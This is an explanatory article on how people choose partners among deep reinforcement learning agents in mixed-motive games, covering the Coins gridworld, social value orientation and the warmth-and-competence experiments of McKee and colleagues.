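# How people choose among deep reinforcement learning agents as partners in mixed-motive games

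## What does it mean for a person to choose a trained agent as a partner?

People who play a short computer game with artificial agents prefer the agents that seem well-intentioned, and this impression of warmth predicts their preferences better than the points they earn with each agent. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2024) found this in three experiments with 501 participants, reported in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*. Participants said which agents they preferred in two of the experiments and decided whether to play with an agent again in the third.

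The agents were neural networks that had learned the game by trial and error. In the third experiment, participants could choose to have another minute with the same agent or a minute alone. This was a small choice, but most studies of people and trained agents do not let participants refuse the agent. Biologists and economists call the ability to accept, refuse or leave an interaction partner "partner choice".

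### Games in which interests partly agree

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by how far the players' interests agree. In games of pure common interest, whatever raises one player's payoff raises the other's. In games of pure conflict, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. All games between these extremes are mixed-motive, and they cover a wide range. Two players with two options each can face 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

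The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small example. Two players, here Red and Blue, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the table, Red's payoff comes first.

| | Blue cooperates | Blue defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Red cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Red defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Red gets one point more by defecting, whatever Blue does. If Blue cooperates, Red gets 3 instead of 2, and if Blue defects, Red gets 0 instead of −1. The same is true for Blue. So two players who each follow their own interest both defect and get 0, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player could gain by changing only their own choice.

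A mixed-motive game of this kind is a social dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly. Some mixed-motive games are not social dilemmas. For example, two friends who want to eat together but like different restaurants have mixed motives, yet neither gains by going off alone.

A game in which each player chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, is too simple to represent most interactions between people, or between people and machines. A Markov game models interactions over many steps. It consists of a set of states (the situations the players can be in), a set of actions for each player, a rule giving the probability of each next state after both players act, and a reward for each player at every step. According to *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), a game is cooperative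 if the players' rewards are identical, adversarial if they always sum to zero, and mixed-motive if they neither fully align nor strictly oppose each other.

Cooperation in a Markov game is a pattern across many moves rather than a single action, so the dilemma has to be stated in terms of policies. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of taking each action. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) defines cooperative policies as those that maximise the sum of both players' rewards. It calls a game a social dilemma if no pair of cooperative policies is an equilibrium, so when one player commits to cooperating, the other can always earn more by exploiting that player.

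### How an agent learns a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training repeats this many times and shifts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, towards actions that lead to more reward over the long run. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy. In the experiments with people, the network took in an image of the cells around the agent and output a probability for each possible move.

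Designers choose the game, the network and the reward, but the agent learns its behaviour through training instead of having it written by hand. How it treats other players depends heavily on whether its reward includes theirs. Agents usually train with copies of themselves, which is called self-play. This requires no human players, which matters when training is long. McKee and colleagues, for example, trained their agents for 50 million steps.

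### The game Coins

Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced Coins as a social dilemma that is simple enough to analyse but still requires agents to learn how to play. Two players, each assigned a colour, move around a small grid (a gridworld). Coins in the two colours appear at random, and a player picks one up by stepping onto it. The player who takes a coin gains 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

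*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), the conference version of the human experiments, describes the game in detail. The room measured 11 by 11 cells. Each game lasted 300 steps, about one minute, and at each step a player could move up, down, left or right or stay put. Each free cell had a 1-in-2,000 chance per step of producing a coin, with both colours equally likely. Games therefore produced at most about eighteen coins on average, so a handful of pickups could decide how a game went. A ticker at the top of the screen listed the three latest pickups, but participants saw no running score.

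The first experiment used the original payoffs and the other two used a shifted version:

| Coin picked up | Original: taker | Original: other player | Shifted: taker | Shifted: other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taker's own colour | +1 | 0 | +3 | +2 |
| Other player's colour | +1 | −2 | +3 | 0 |

Suppose the room holds two red and two blue coins. Under the original payoffs, if each player collects only its own colour, each earns 2 points and the pair earns 4. If Red instead takes whatever is nearest, and gets both red coins and one blue coin before Blue can reach it, Red earns 3. Blue earns 1 for the remaining blue coin but loses 2 for the one Red took, so Blue finishes on −1 and the pair on 2. If both players take whatever is nearest and each gets one coin of each colour, each earns 2, loses 2 and finishes on 0.

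These are the four payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Taking a coin that its owner would otherwise have collected earns the taker 1 point and leaves the owner 3 points worse off (the point it would have earned, plus the penalty). If Red were fast enough to take all four coins, it would finish with 4 points and Blue with −4.

Selfish training leads agents to mutual defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs of agents in self-play under each of two reward schemes. Agents that received only their own points learned to pick up coins of every colour, while agents that received the sum of both players' points learned to take only coins of their own colour. In a later tournament with games of fixed length, two cooperatively trained agents averaged 68 points each and two selfish ones averaged 2. The differences the paper reports imply that a selfish agent facing a cooperative one scored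 about 109 points, while the cooperative agent scored about −56. The learned policies therefore reproduce the Prisoner's Dilemma on a larger scale, including the incentive to exploit an unconditional cooperator. The agents that people later encountered also differed in how much weight their training put on the other player's reward (their social value orientation).

McKee and colleagues added 2 to every entry in the payoff table because people react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. In the four-coin example, restraint on both sides then gives 10 points each, one-sided grabbing gives 11 to the grabber and 7 to the other player, and mutual grabbing gives 8 each. Every score is 8 points higher than before, but the temptation to grab is unchanged, so McKee and colleagues treat the dilemma as preserved.

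That is right as long as the players collect the same number of coins either way, but less so for a coin that its owner would never have reached. Taking such a coin lowers the pair's total score by one point under the original rules (+1 and −2) but raises it by three under the shifted rules (+3 and 0). The shifted game is therefore somewhat gentler, and a co-player can never directly lower a person's score, only get to coins first. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) also changes the penalty, using −1 instead of −2, so scores from different papers on "Coins" are not always comparable.

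### Warmth and competence

Someone watching a co-player may wonder whether it is after their coins and whether it is good at getting what it is after. Social psychologists have found the same two questions behind most judgements of other people. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007) review this work in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* and name the two dimensions warmth and competence. Warmth covers perceived intent, including friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity and trustworthiness, while competence covers perceived ability, such as intelligence, skill and efficacy. They offer an evolutionary explanation, that an animal meeting a stranger has to work out first whether the stranger intends harm and then whether it can act on that intent.

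Warmth tends to weigh more than competence when people judge others. In one study of 200 trait words that Fiske and colleagues cite, warmth traits had a weight of 0.58 in overall evaluations and competence traits 0.42. The review's explanation, which fits Coins well, is that traits like kindness or aggression are "other-profitable", meaning they help or hurt the people nearby, while skill and efficiency are "self-profitable", meaning they mainly serve whoever has them. Impressions of warmth are also easier to lose than to gain. A single mean act can undo a reputation for kindness because observers attribute it to character, but they attribute a hostile person's occasional nice gesture to circumstances. A few blunders do much less damage to a reputation for competence.

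All of this evidence concerns people judging other people, and the evolutionary story is an interpretation of it. (Fiske also co-authored the Coins experiments, so the framework and its test are not independent.) It was an open question whether anyone would see warmth in a coloured figure moving around a grid. McKee and colleagues asked participants to rate, on five-point scales, how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" each co-player was. Perceived warmth is the average of the first two ratings, and perceived competence is the average of the last two.

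In Coins, an agent's warmth and competence can vary separately. A selfish but skilful agent takes a short path to the nearest coin, whatever its colour, so it also takes coins that belong to the person playing with it. A kind but clumsy agent heads for coins of its own colour, but it wastes many moves and sometimes takes its partner's coins by mistake. People should see the first agent as cold and competent, and the second as warm and incompetent. Solomon Asch's experiments of 1946 suggest how much the combination matters, since people judged an intelligent person to be wise if they also believed the person was warm, but sly if they believed the person was cold.

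In games of pure common interest, a more able partner is a better one because both players want the same thing. In Coins, it depends on what the partner uses its ability for, since a selfish agent that plays badly takes fewer of the other player's coins than a skilled selfish agent does.

### Saying and choosing

A stated preference is what people say they prefer when asked. After every two games, participants in the first two experiments marked on a five-point scale which of the two co-players they had preferred. Such questions are easy to ask and let researchers compare every agent with every other. But participants may give the answer they think the researcher hopes for, which psychologists call experimenter demand, and they lose nothing by misreporting their preference.

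In economics, revealed preference means inferring what people want from what they choose when the choice has consequences. In the third experiment, each participant played one game with one agent, rated it, and then learned that they would play one more game, either with the same agent or alone, and could choose which. Participants earned 2 cents per point, so a bad choice could cost them money. McKee and colleagues compare the decision to that of a commuter who, after a few trial rides in a self-driving car, can adopt the technology or go back to driving.

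The comparison is fair but limited. Having money at stake makes participants less likely to choose what they think the experimenter wants, but it doesn't eliminate that influence, as McKee and colleagues acknowledge. A yes or no also gives less information than a ranking. And because the alternative was playing alone, a refusal could mean that the participant disliked that particular agent or just wanted to have the coins to themselves. The experiment shows which agents people preferred to having no partner, but it did not let them choose one agent over another.

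### Why researchers compared agents by score

Much of the field's habit comes from the two-player games of pure conflict for which reinforcement learning became known, such as backgammon, chess and Go. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) observes that evaluation is easy in these games because it only requires checking whether the AI beat its opponent. Dafoe and colleagues also found a tilt toward conflict in citпрations. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10 to 15 per cent of citations of multi-agent work were to studies of conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research.

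Researchers studying cooperation mostly chose games of pure common interest, such as Overcooked, in which players prepare meals together, and the card game Hanabi. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested 241 people playing Hanabi and found that the final score only weakly predicted how much they liked an AI teammate. It had seemed natural to assume that people would like a partner who raised the score, since both players share it. Score is also convenient because self-play produces it without a human, whereas the paper points out that training takes so long that direct human feedback during it is almost never practical.

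Practice is changing unevenly. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) still presents task scores as its main result and treats questionnaire ratings of trust and satisfaction as complementary. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports both scores and a final ranking by 66 participants, 48 of whom put the highest-scoring of three AI partners first. One would hope for such agreement in a shared task, and it shows that score is sometimes a good guide to which partner people prefer. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* that the field still needs reliable questionnaires for how cooperation with an AI feels, and they offer two of their own, which they tested on 409 people.

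In a mixed-motive game, "score" can mean the agent's score, the person's score, or the sum of the two. An agent that grabs every coin can raise its own score while sharply lowering the other two. McKee and colleagues compared perceived warmth with the participant's score, meaning the points the human player earned. This is the hardest of the three tests for warmth, because a person who cares only about their own earnings should choose a partner on that score alone.

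## How is concern for others measured in people and built into an agent?

The agents in the Coins experiments differed in how much weight their training put on the other player's reward. An angle called social value orientation (SVO) set that weight. It comes from social psychology, where researchers have used it to describe people since the 1970s.

### Scoring a person

A person's moves in a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma are a poor guide to how much they care about the other player. Someone who defects may be selfish, or may be willing to cooperate but expect the other player to defect. In 1968 the psychologists David Messick and Charles McClintock avoided this problem by letting one person decide alone. Suppose someone chooses 85 points each over 100 for themselves and 10 for a stranger. They have given up 15 points so that the stranger gets 75 more, and expectations about the stranger's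 behavior can't explain the choice because the stranger makes no decision.

In 1973, Donald Griesinger and James Livingston put such choices on a graph, with a person's own outcome on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis. Each division of points is a location on the graph, and a person's preference is a direction, measured as an angle from the horizontal axis. At 0° only one's own points count. At 45° a point for the other person counts as much as a point for oneself, and at 90° only the other person's points count. Angles below 0° represent competitive preferences, and at −45° a person wants to be as far ahead of the other as possible. Psychologists had previously sorted people into types, but the angle places them on a continuous scale.

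Wim Liebrand turned the graph into a test in 1984, and he and McClintock published a computerised version in 1988. The test places 24 evenly spaced points on a circle and asks people to choose between each pair of neighbours. On a circle of radius 100, one choice is between 100 points for yourself and none for the other person, or 97 for yourself and 26 for them. Someone with a preference of, say, 30° should always pick the point closer to 30°. Adding up all 24 choices as arrows from the centre gives one long arrow in roughly that direction, and its length shows how consistently the person chose.

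Many people do not choose consistently on this ring measure. In *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) introduced a shorter test, the slider measure, and gave both tests to a small sample of 56 people, not all of whom finished every session. On the slider, 98 per cent gave answers that fit a single ranking of preferences, compared with 55 per cent on the ring. Slider scores from two sessions a week apart correlated at 0.92, while ring scores taken two weeks apart correlated at 0.60.

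The slider has six main items. Each is a line of possible divisions running between two of four ideals, which are altruistic (50 for self, 100 for other), prosocial (85, 85), individualistic (100, 50) and competitive (85, 15). The person marks the division they like best on each line. Here are the answers of an imaginary woman who gives up points whenever the other person gains more than she loses, and otherwise keeps them. Each pair lists her own points first.

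| Item | One end of the line | Other end | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 50, 100 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 100, 50 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |

The score is the angle

SVO = arctan [(mean for other − 50) / (mean for self − 50)].

Her choices give her 84.2 points on average and the other person 75.8. Subtracting 50 from each moves the origin to the centre of the circle and leaves 34.2 and 25.8. The arctangent of 25.8/34.2 is about 37.1°. Murphy and colleagues class scores above 57.15° as altruistic, those from 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial, those from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic and anything lower as competitive. She is therefore prosocial, as were about 59 per cent of their participants. About 35 per cent were individualistic, and very few were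 competitive.

The boundaries fall in odd places because the six lines cover only part of the circle. A perfect altruist scores 61.39° on the slider rather than 90°. The scores are also coarse. Anyone who simply weighs the two payoffs, and values the other person's point at more than 0.43 and less than 1 of their own, would give the same six answers as the woman above. Those weights correspond to angles between 23° and 45° on Griesinger and Livingston's graph, but the slider scores them all as 37.1°. A person's slider score is therefore not quite the same quantity as the angle a designer sets in an agent, although both are called SVO.

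### How well the score predicts cooperation

People with higher scores cooperate more, but the relationship is modest. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.30, so SVO accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in cooperation. The correlation was 0.39 in studies that did not pay participants and 0.23 in studies that did. It was also higher in games about contributing to others (0.29) than in games about taking from a common stock (0.22). Coins is a game about taking, and the participants who played it with agents earned money, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to how people themselves would play it.

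Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found nearly the same overall correlation, 0.32, across 39 studies with about 5,500 participants. Many studies use a cruder test that only sorts people into types, which might lower the correlation. The slider doesn't seem to do much better, though. When Murphy and colleagues had 100 people fill it in and then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with a chance of real payment, the correlation was 0.24.

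*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) analysed 770 studies of how people with different traits behave in six economic games. Across 51 traits, the average correlations with prosocial behaviour ran from −0.18 to 0.26. Knowing one of these traits therefore doesn't let an observer predict with much confidence what a given person will do in a given game.

### Turning the angle into a reward

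Interdependence theory, which Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in 1978, explains how such preferences enter a game. The rules fix the "given" payoffs, but players act on "effective" payoffs, meaning the outcomes as each of them values them. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, where mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator loses 1. If Red cares equally about both players, Red's effective payoff is the sum of the two:

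| | Blue cooperates | Blue defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Red cooperates** | 4 | 2 |
| **Red defects** | 2 | 0 |

Red now does better by cooperating, whatever Blue does, although the rules have not changed. In this game, Red loses 1 point by cooperating and Blue gains 3, so cooperating is the better choice for Red if it values Blue's points at more than a third of its own. A weight of one third corresponds to an angle of about 18.4°.

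A reinforcement learning agent already acts on whatever reward its designer feeds it, so a designer can apply the same transformation directly. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, did this in two steps. They first summarised who was getting what at a given moment as a "reward angle":

θ(R) = atan (mean reward of the others / own reward).

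If an agent earns 6 and the others average 2, the reward angle is about 18.4°. If everyone earns the same, it is 45°. The agent then receives its own reward minus a penalty for straying from a target angle, which is its SVO:

U = own reward − w · |target angle − θ(R)|.

The number w sets how much the penalty matters. For each game, McKee and colleagues tried several values of w on populations of altruists and kept the one that gave the highest combined return.

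The labels don't quite match the incentives this formula creates. An agent with a target of 45° receives the same penalty for earning 2 while the others average 6 as for earning 6 while they average 2, so it has an incentive to keep shares equal as well as to earn reward for itself. An agent with a target of 90° is not a pure altruist, because it still counts its own reward in full, even though the penalty pushes it towards leaving everything to the others.

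For the agents that people met in Coins, McKee and colleagues replaced the penalty with a projection:

U = own reward · cos θ + mean reward of the others · sin θ.

On Griesinger and Livingston's graph, this means plotting the two rewards as a point, drawing a line from the origin at angle θ, and measuring how far along that line the point lies, with no w to choose. At 0° the agent receives only its own reward, at 45° it receives 0.71 times the sum of both players' rewards, and at 90° it receives only the other player's reward.

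The two formulas happen to match two kinds of prosocial person, those who want equal outcomes and those who want the largest total. Murphy and colleagues used nine extra slider items to tell them apart. Among 79 consistently prosocial participants, 54 per cent were closer to wanting equality and 45 per cent to wanting the largest total. At 45°, the penalty formula favours equality, while the projection formula gives the same reward for 2 points each as for 4 points for one player and none for the other. The "prosocial" agents from 2020 and those in Coins are therefore set to the same angle but rewarded for different outcomes.

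### What the angle does in Coins

Under the original payoffs of Coins, any coin is worth 1 point to the player who takes it, and the other player loses 2 if the coin was theirs. Putting these numbers into the projection gives the reward that an agent receives for each kind of pickup:

| Event | Formula | 0° | 26.6° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes its own coin | cos θ | 1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0 |
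| Agent takes the other player's coin | cos θ − 2 sin θ | 1 | 0 | −0.71 | −2 |
| Other player takes their own coin | sin θ | 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Other player takes the agent's coin | sin θ − 2 cos θ | −2 | −1.34 | −0.71 | 1 |

An agent at 0° gains the same from a coin of either colour, so it should take whichever is nearest. An agent at 45° loses by taking the other player's coin. The change from gain to loss occurs where cos θ = 2 sin θ, or tan θ = 1/2, at about 26.6°.

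That calculation compares taking a coin with nobody taking it. Often the real alternative is that its owner collects it a few steps later, which is worth sin θ to the agent. Taking the coin then pays only if cos θ − 2 sin θ is more than sin θ, so the threshold falls to tan θ = 1/3, or 18.4°, the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. An agent set between 18.4° and 26.6° would have reason to take the other player's coins only when the owner was not going to reach them. (All this ignores the time an agent spends walking, which matters in a one-minute game.)

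The angle varies smoothly, but the incentive to take or leave a coin reverses within a narrow band of angles. An agent at 10° should behave much like one at 0°, and an agent at 35° much like one at 45°. McKee and colleagues tested people only with agents at 0° and 45°, which are well outside the band on either side. This was a sensible way to get two visibly different co-players, and participants did see the 45° agents as much warmer. But because the experiments compared only two styles of play, they cannot show how people would respond to a gradual increase in concern.

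The training results roughly matched the predictions in the table. The 0° agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to avoid those of the other player's colour, so a pair's combined score stayed around zero. The 45° agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to avoid the other player's coins, and their combined score rose.

At 90° the formula fails because it gives the agent no reason to pick up any coins. Picking up its own coins is worth nothing to it, and picking up the other player's is worth −2. It gains only when the other player collects coins, and it can do little to help except stay out of the way. Two such agents would have no reason to move, so both would earn nothing, and each would be better off by its own altruistic standard if the other were selfish.

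The shifted payoffs in the second and third experiments change these sums. An agent that collects its own coin earns 3 points and gives the other player 2, so even a 90° agent has a reason to collect it. An agent that collects the other player's coin earns 3 and takes no points directly from the other player. At 45°, collecting that coin is worth 2.12, which is less than the 3.54 from letting its owner collect it but more than leaving it uncollected. An agent trained at 45° on the shifted payoffs should therefore pick up coins that their owner cannot reach.

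The agents people met seem not to have trained on those payoffs. McKee and colleagues describe one set of four agents. Selfish pairs that collect plenty of coins can have a combined score near zero only under the original rules, because the shifted game has no negative payoffs. If the agents did train under the original rules, participants in the later experiments played with prosocial agents that had learned more restraint than the same reward formula would have produced in the new game.

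### Populations with one angle or many

In the 2020 study, which did not involve people, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents with the penalty formula and drew groups of five to play two games in which the harm from selfish behavior appears slowly. In HarvestPatch, players eat apples that grow in patches. Apples regrow only while others remain nearby, so eating the last apple in a patch destroys the patch permanently. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, and cleaning earns nothing. Players in both games can also fire a beam that takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter. Selfish agents used the beam heavily at the start of training and then stopped.

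In some populations, every agent had the same angle. In mixed populations, each agent's angle was drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The table gives the average combined return and an equality score from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all agents get the same).

| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
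|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

A target angle of 45° was enough to make agents leave each other's coins alone in Coins, but it had almost no effect in Cleanup. One likely reason is that five agents who all earn very little are already sharing equally, so the penalty formula gives them no incentive to clean the river. The timing also differs, since the benefit of cleaning comes late and is spread over the whole group, while the cleaner loses apples immediately.

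The uniform altruists earned a high combined return but shared it very unequally. Most of them worked for the group, while a few specialised in eating what that work made possible. McKee and colleagues point out that Kelley and Thibaut had noticed a similar problem in two-person games. If one player is already maximising the other's outcome, the other does better by following their own interest than by being equally selfless. The combined return, the field's usual measure, does not show this kind of inequality.

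The researchers therefore compared median returns, which a few very successful agents cannot pull up. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. Both differences were statistically significant, and the paper concludes that populations with diverse angles do better.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because uniform and mixed populations can be compared directly only at 45°. The uniform populations had angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, while the mixed ones had means from 15° to 75°. At 45°, the mixed populations did slightly better in HarvestPatch, but by less than they differed from one another, and in Cleanup both kinds earned almost nothing. The striking Cleanup result comes from mixed populations with a mean of 75°, and the study had no uniform population at that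 angle. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles was associated with slightly higher medians in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but Cleanup showed no significant effect of this kind. A high angle below 90° may account for most of the benefit, with or without variety.

The evidence that the angle shapes individual behaviour is stronger. McKee and colleagues took one successful mixed population from each game and watched 100 further episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles spared more of the last apples and kept further away from other agents, which protected the patches. In Cleanup, they removed more pollution and set off for the river while apples were still in view. Overall, the agents ended up somewhat more selfish than their target angles specified.

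Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used the projection formula and tested more kinds of game. Two players gather green (cooperative) and red (selfish) resources, and when one hits the other with a beam, both receive a payoff that depends on the mix each is carrying. The payoffs follow the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt or Chicken. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff, but a lone cooperator gets nothing. In Chicken, each player does best by being selfish while the other cooperates, but if both are selfish, both get nothing.

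Four agents trained together at SVO angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° learned to play quite differently from each other, cooperating more at higher angles. Four agents trained without SVO all played alike. Madhushani and colleagues then trained a new, selfish agent against each group and tested it with unfamiliar partners, on a scale where the best agent in each test scores 1 and the worst scores 0. In Stag hunt, the agent trained against the varied group learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. It scored 0.88, compared with 0.86 for the agent trained against the group without SVO. It scored lower than the other agent in Chicken (0.70 against 0.75) and the Prisoner's Dilemma (0.74 against 0.78). These differences are small, given that each average comes from only three training runs.

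The failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma arose because the SVO agents had learned either to always cooperate or to always defect, whatever their partner did. A selfish learner does best against such partners by always defecting, so it learned to do that. It then played badly with unfamiliar partners who would have returned its cooperation.

### Where the analogy with people fails

Psychologists infer a person's SVO angle from past choices, whereas a designer sets an agent's angle before it has made any. In people, the angle is one of several influences on cooperation, and expectations are a stronger one. Pletzer and colleagues found that cooperation correlated at 0.63 with how much cooperation people expected from the other player, about twice the correlation for SVO. Prosocial people expect more cooperation, which accounts for a bit over a third of the link between SVO and behaviour.

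Selfish people also respond to how much cooperation they expect from others. Among individualists and competitors, the correlation between the cooperation they expected and their own was 0.58. Among prosocial people it was 0.68, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pletzer and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 104 studies in which the correlation was the same whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice. This suggests that people aren't merely reporting optimistic expectations to justify a choice they have already made.

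The reward formula has no term for expectations or for the other player's recent actions. An agent with a fixed angle can still learn to respond to its partner, as the entirely selfish learner in Stag hunt did, but it must train with partners who differ from each other or react to its behaviour. The Coins agents trained with copies of themselves, and a 45° agent's copy learned to leave its coins alone. A prosocial person who sees a co-player repeatedly grab coins will probably expect this to continue and start grabbing too. For the 45° agent, taking a coin in return is still worth −0.71, however many of its own coins the other player has taken.

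## What did the experiments with the game Coins find?

McKee and colleagues had people play Coins with four agents, two selfish (SVO of 0°) and two prosocial (SVO of 45°). One agent of each kind played as it had learned to, while the other made half its moves at random.

The researchers predicted that people would prefer agents that seemed warm and competent, and that these impressions would help predict preferences even after taking the participant's score into account. They also expected people to write more positively about agents they had rated that way. All three predictions held for warmth. The results for competence were mixed, and in two of the three experiments people leaned towards agents that seemed less competent.

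### Building the four agents

All the agents learned by advantage actor-critic, a method that uses a network with two outputs. The actor gives the probability of each move, and the critic estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation. Training makes a move more likely if it turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turns out worse. The SVO angle changes the reward that reaches the critic. The agents trained in 150 copies of the game at once, in rooms of varying size. Each training game lasted 500 steps, compared with 300 in the one-minute games with people.

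The random moves came from a component that McKee and colleagues call a "trembling hand", a game theory term for a player who sometimes moves by accident. They added it only after training, so the agents never learned to compensate for it. Each time the network chose a move, the component had a 50 per cent chance of replacing it with a random one. An agent has only five options at each step, so the random move sometimes matches the intended one. If all five are equally likely, the trembling agents still made their intended move about 60 per cent of the time.

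| | No random moves | Half of moves random |
|---|---|---|
| **SVO 0°** | Expected to seem cold and competent | Expected to seem cold and incompetent |
| **SVO 45°** | Expected to seem warm and competent | Expected to seem warm and incompetent |

Before the experiments, McKee and colleagues tested the agents with between 0 and 100 per cent of their moves random. Agents collected fewer coins as their moves became more random, and the 45° agents also became worse at avoiding the other player's coins. The trembling hand therefore affects both an agent's skill and how many of the other player's coins it takes.

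People and agents also saw the game differently. An agent saw five cells in each direction, so from a corner it saw 36 of the room's 121 cells. People saw the whole room from a fixed viewpoint, because a view that moved with the player's character had confused testers of an early version. A participant could therefore watch an agent leave a coin that was outside the agent's view, and might have taken this for restraint or stupidity.

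### Twelve games, or one game and a choice

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 101 | 99 | 301 |
| Payoffs | Original | Shifted | Shifted |
| Pay per point | 10 cents | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| Agents each person met | All four | All four | One |
| Games with agents | 12 | 12 | 1, plus 1 if they chose it |
| Measure of preference | Rating of one agent against another | Rating of one agent against another | Choice between the same agent and playing alone |

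The participants were US residents who signed up through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for online studies. They first practised alone in a small room, where they had to collect five coins.

In Studies 1 and 2, each participant played three games with each agent. An agent kept its colour throughout the session so that participants could recognise it. After each game, they rated the co-player on a scale from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("somewhat") to 5 ("extremely"), as McKee and colleagues show in the conference version. The twelve games formed six pairs, and participants answered a question about their preference after each pair, so each person compared every agent with every other agent once.

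Study 2 tested whether the results depended on people losing points. In Study 1, each coin lost to the co-player cost a participant 20 cents. Study 2 shifted the payoffs to remove these losses, and participants scored about 27 points higher. The shift added 2 points to both players' scores for every coin that either took, so the increase implies that the two players together collected around 14 coins per game.

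In Study 3, McKee and colleagues assigned each participant one agent at random, so nobody chose between agents. They limited each person to one agent because the order in which people meet several agents can influence their choices, and because long sessions are tiring. Participants rated their agent before they learned that they could choose how to play a second game, so they couldn't adjust their ratings to justify the choice.

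### How the agents came across

McKee and colleagues report the average ratings separately by SVO and by whether the agent made random moves:

| Agents | Warmth, Study 1 | Warmth, Study 2 | Warmth, Study 3 | Competence, Study 1 | Competence, Study 2 | Competence, Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVO 45° | 3.52 | 3.48 | 3.14 | 3.10 | 3.09 | no significant difference |
| SVO 0° | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 3.35 | no significant difference |
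| No random moves | 2.55 | 2.52 | no significant difference | 3.53 | 3.49 | 3.75 |
| Half of moves random | 2.73 | 2.76 | no significant difference | 3.00 | 2.95 | 2.95 |

People readily perceived warmth in the agents, which appeared as coloured figures on a grid. In the first two studies, they rated the prosocial agents about halfway between "somewhat" and "moderately" warm and the selfish agents just below "slightly" warm. In Study 3, the difference was 1.35 points on a five-point scale even after only one minute of play.

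The trembling hand had a smaller effect. Although it randomised half of an agent's moves, it lowered perceived competence by only about half a point in Studies 1 and 2 and by 0.8 in Study 3. The agents therefore varied much more in warmth than in competence, which gave warmth a better chance to explain people's preferences. The relative importance of warmth and competence might have been different if the agents had had similar SVOs and very different skill.

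Participants also rated competence less consistently than warmth. McKee and colleagues measured how well each person's three ratings of the same agent agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was around 0.7 for the two warmth questions and between 0.51 and 0.57 for the two competence questions. Noisy ratings are weaker predictors, so competence may have been a poor predictor partly because it is hard to judge in a one-minute game.

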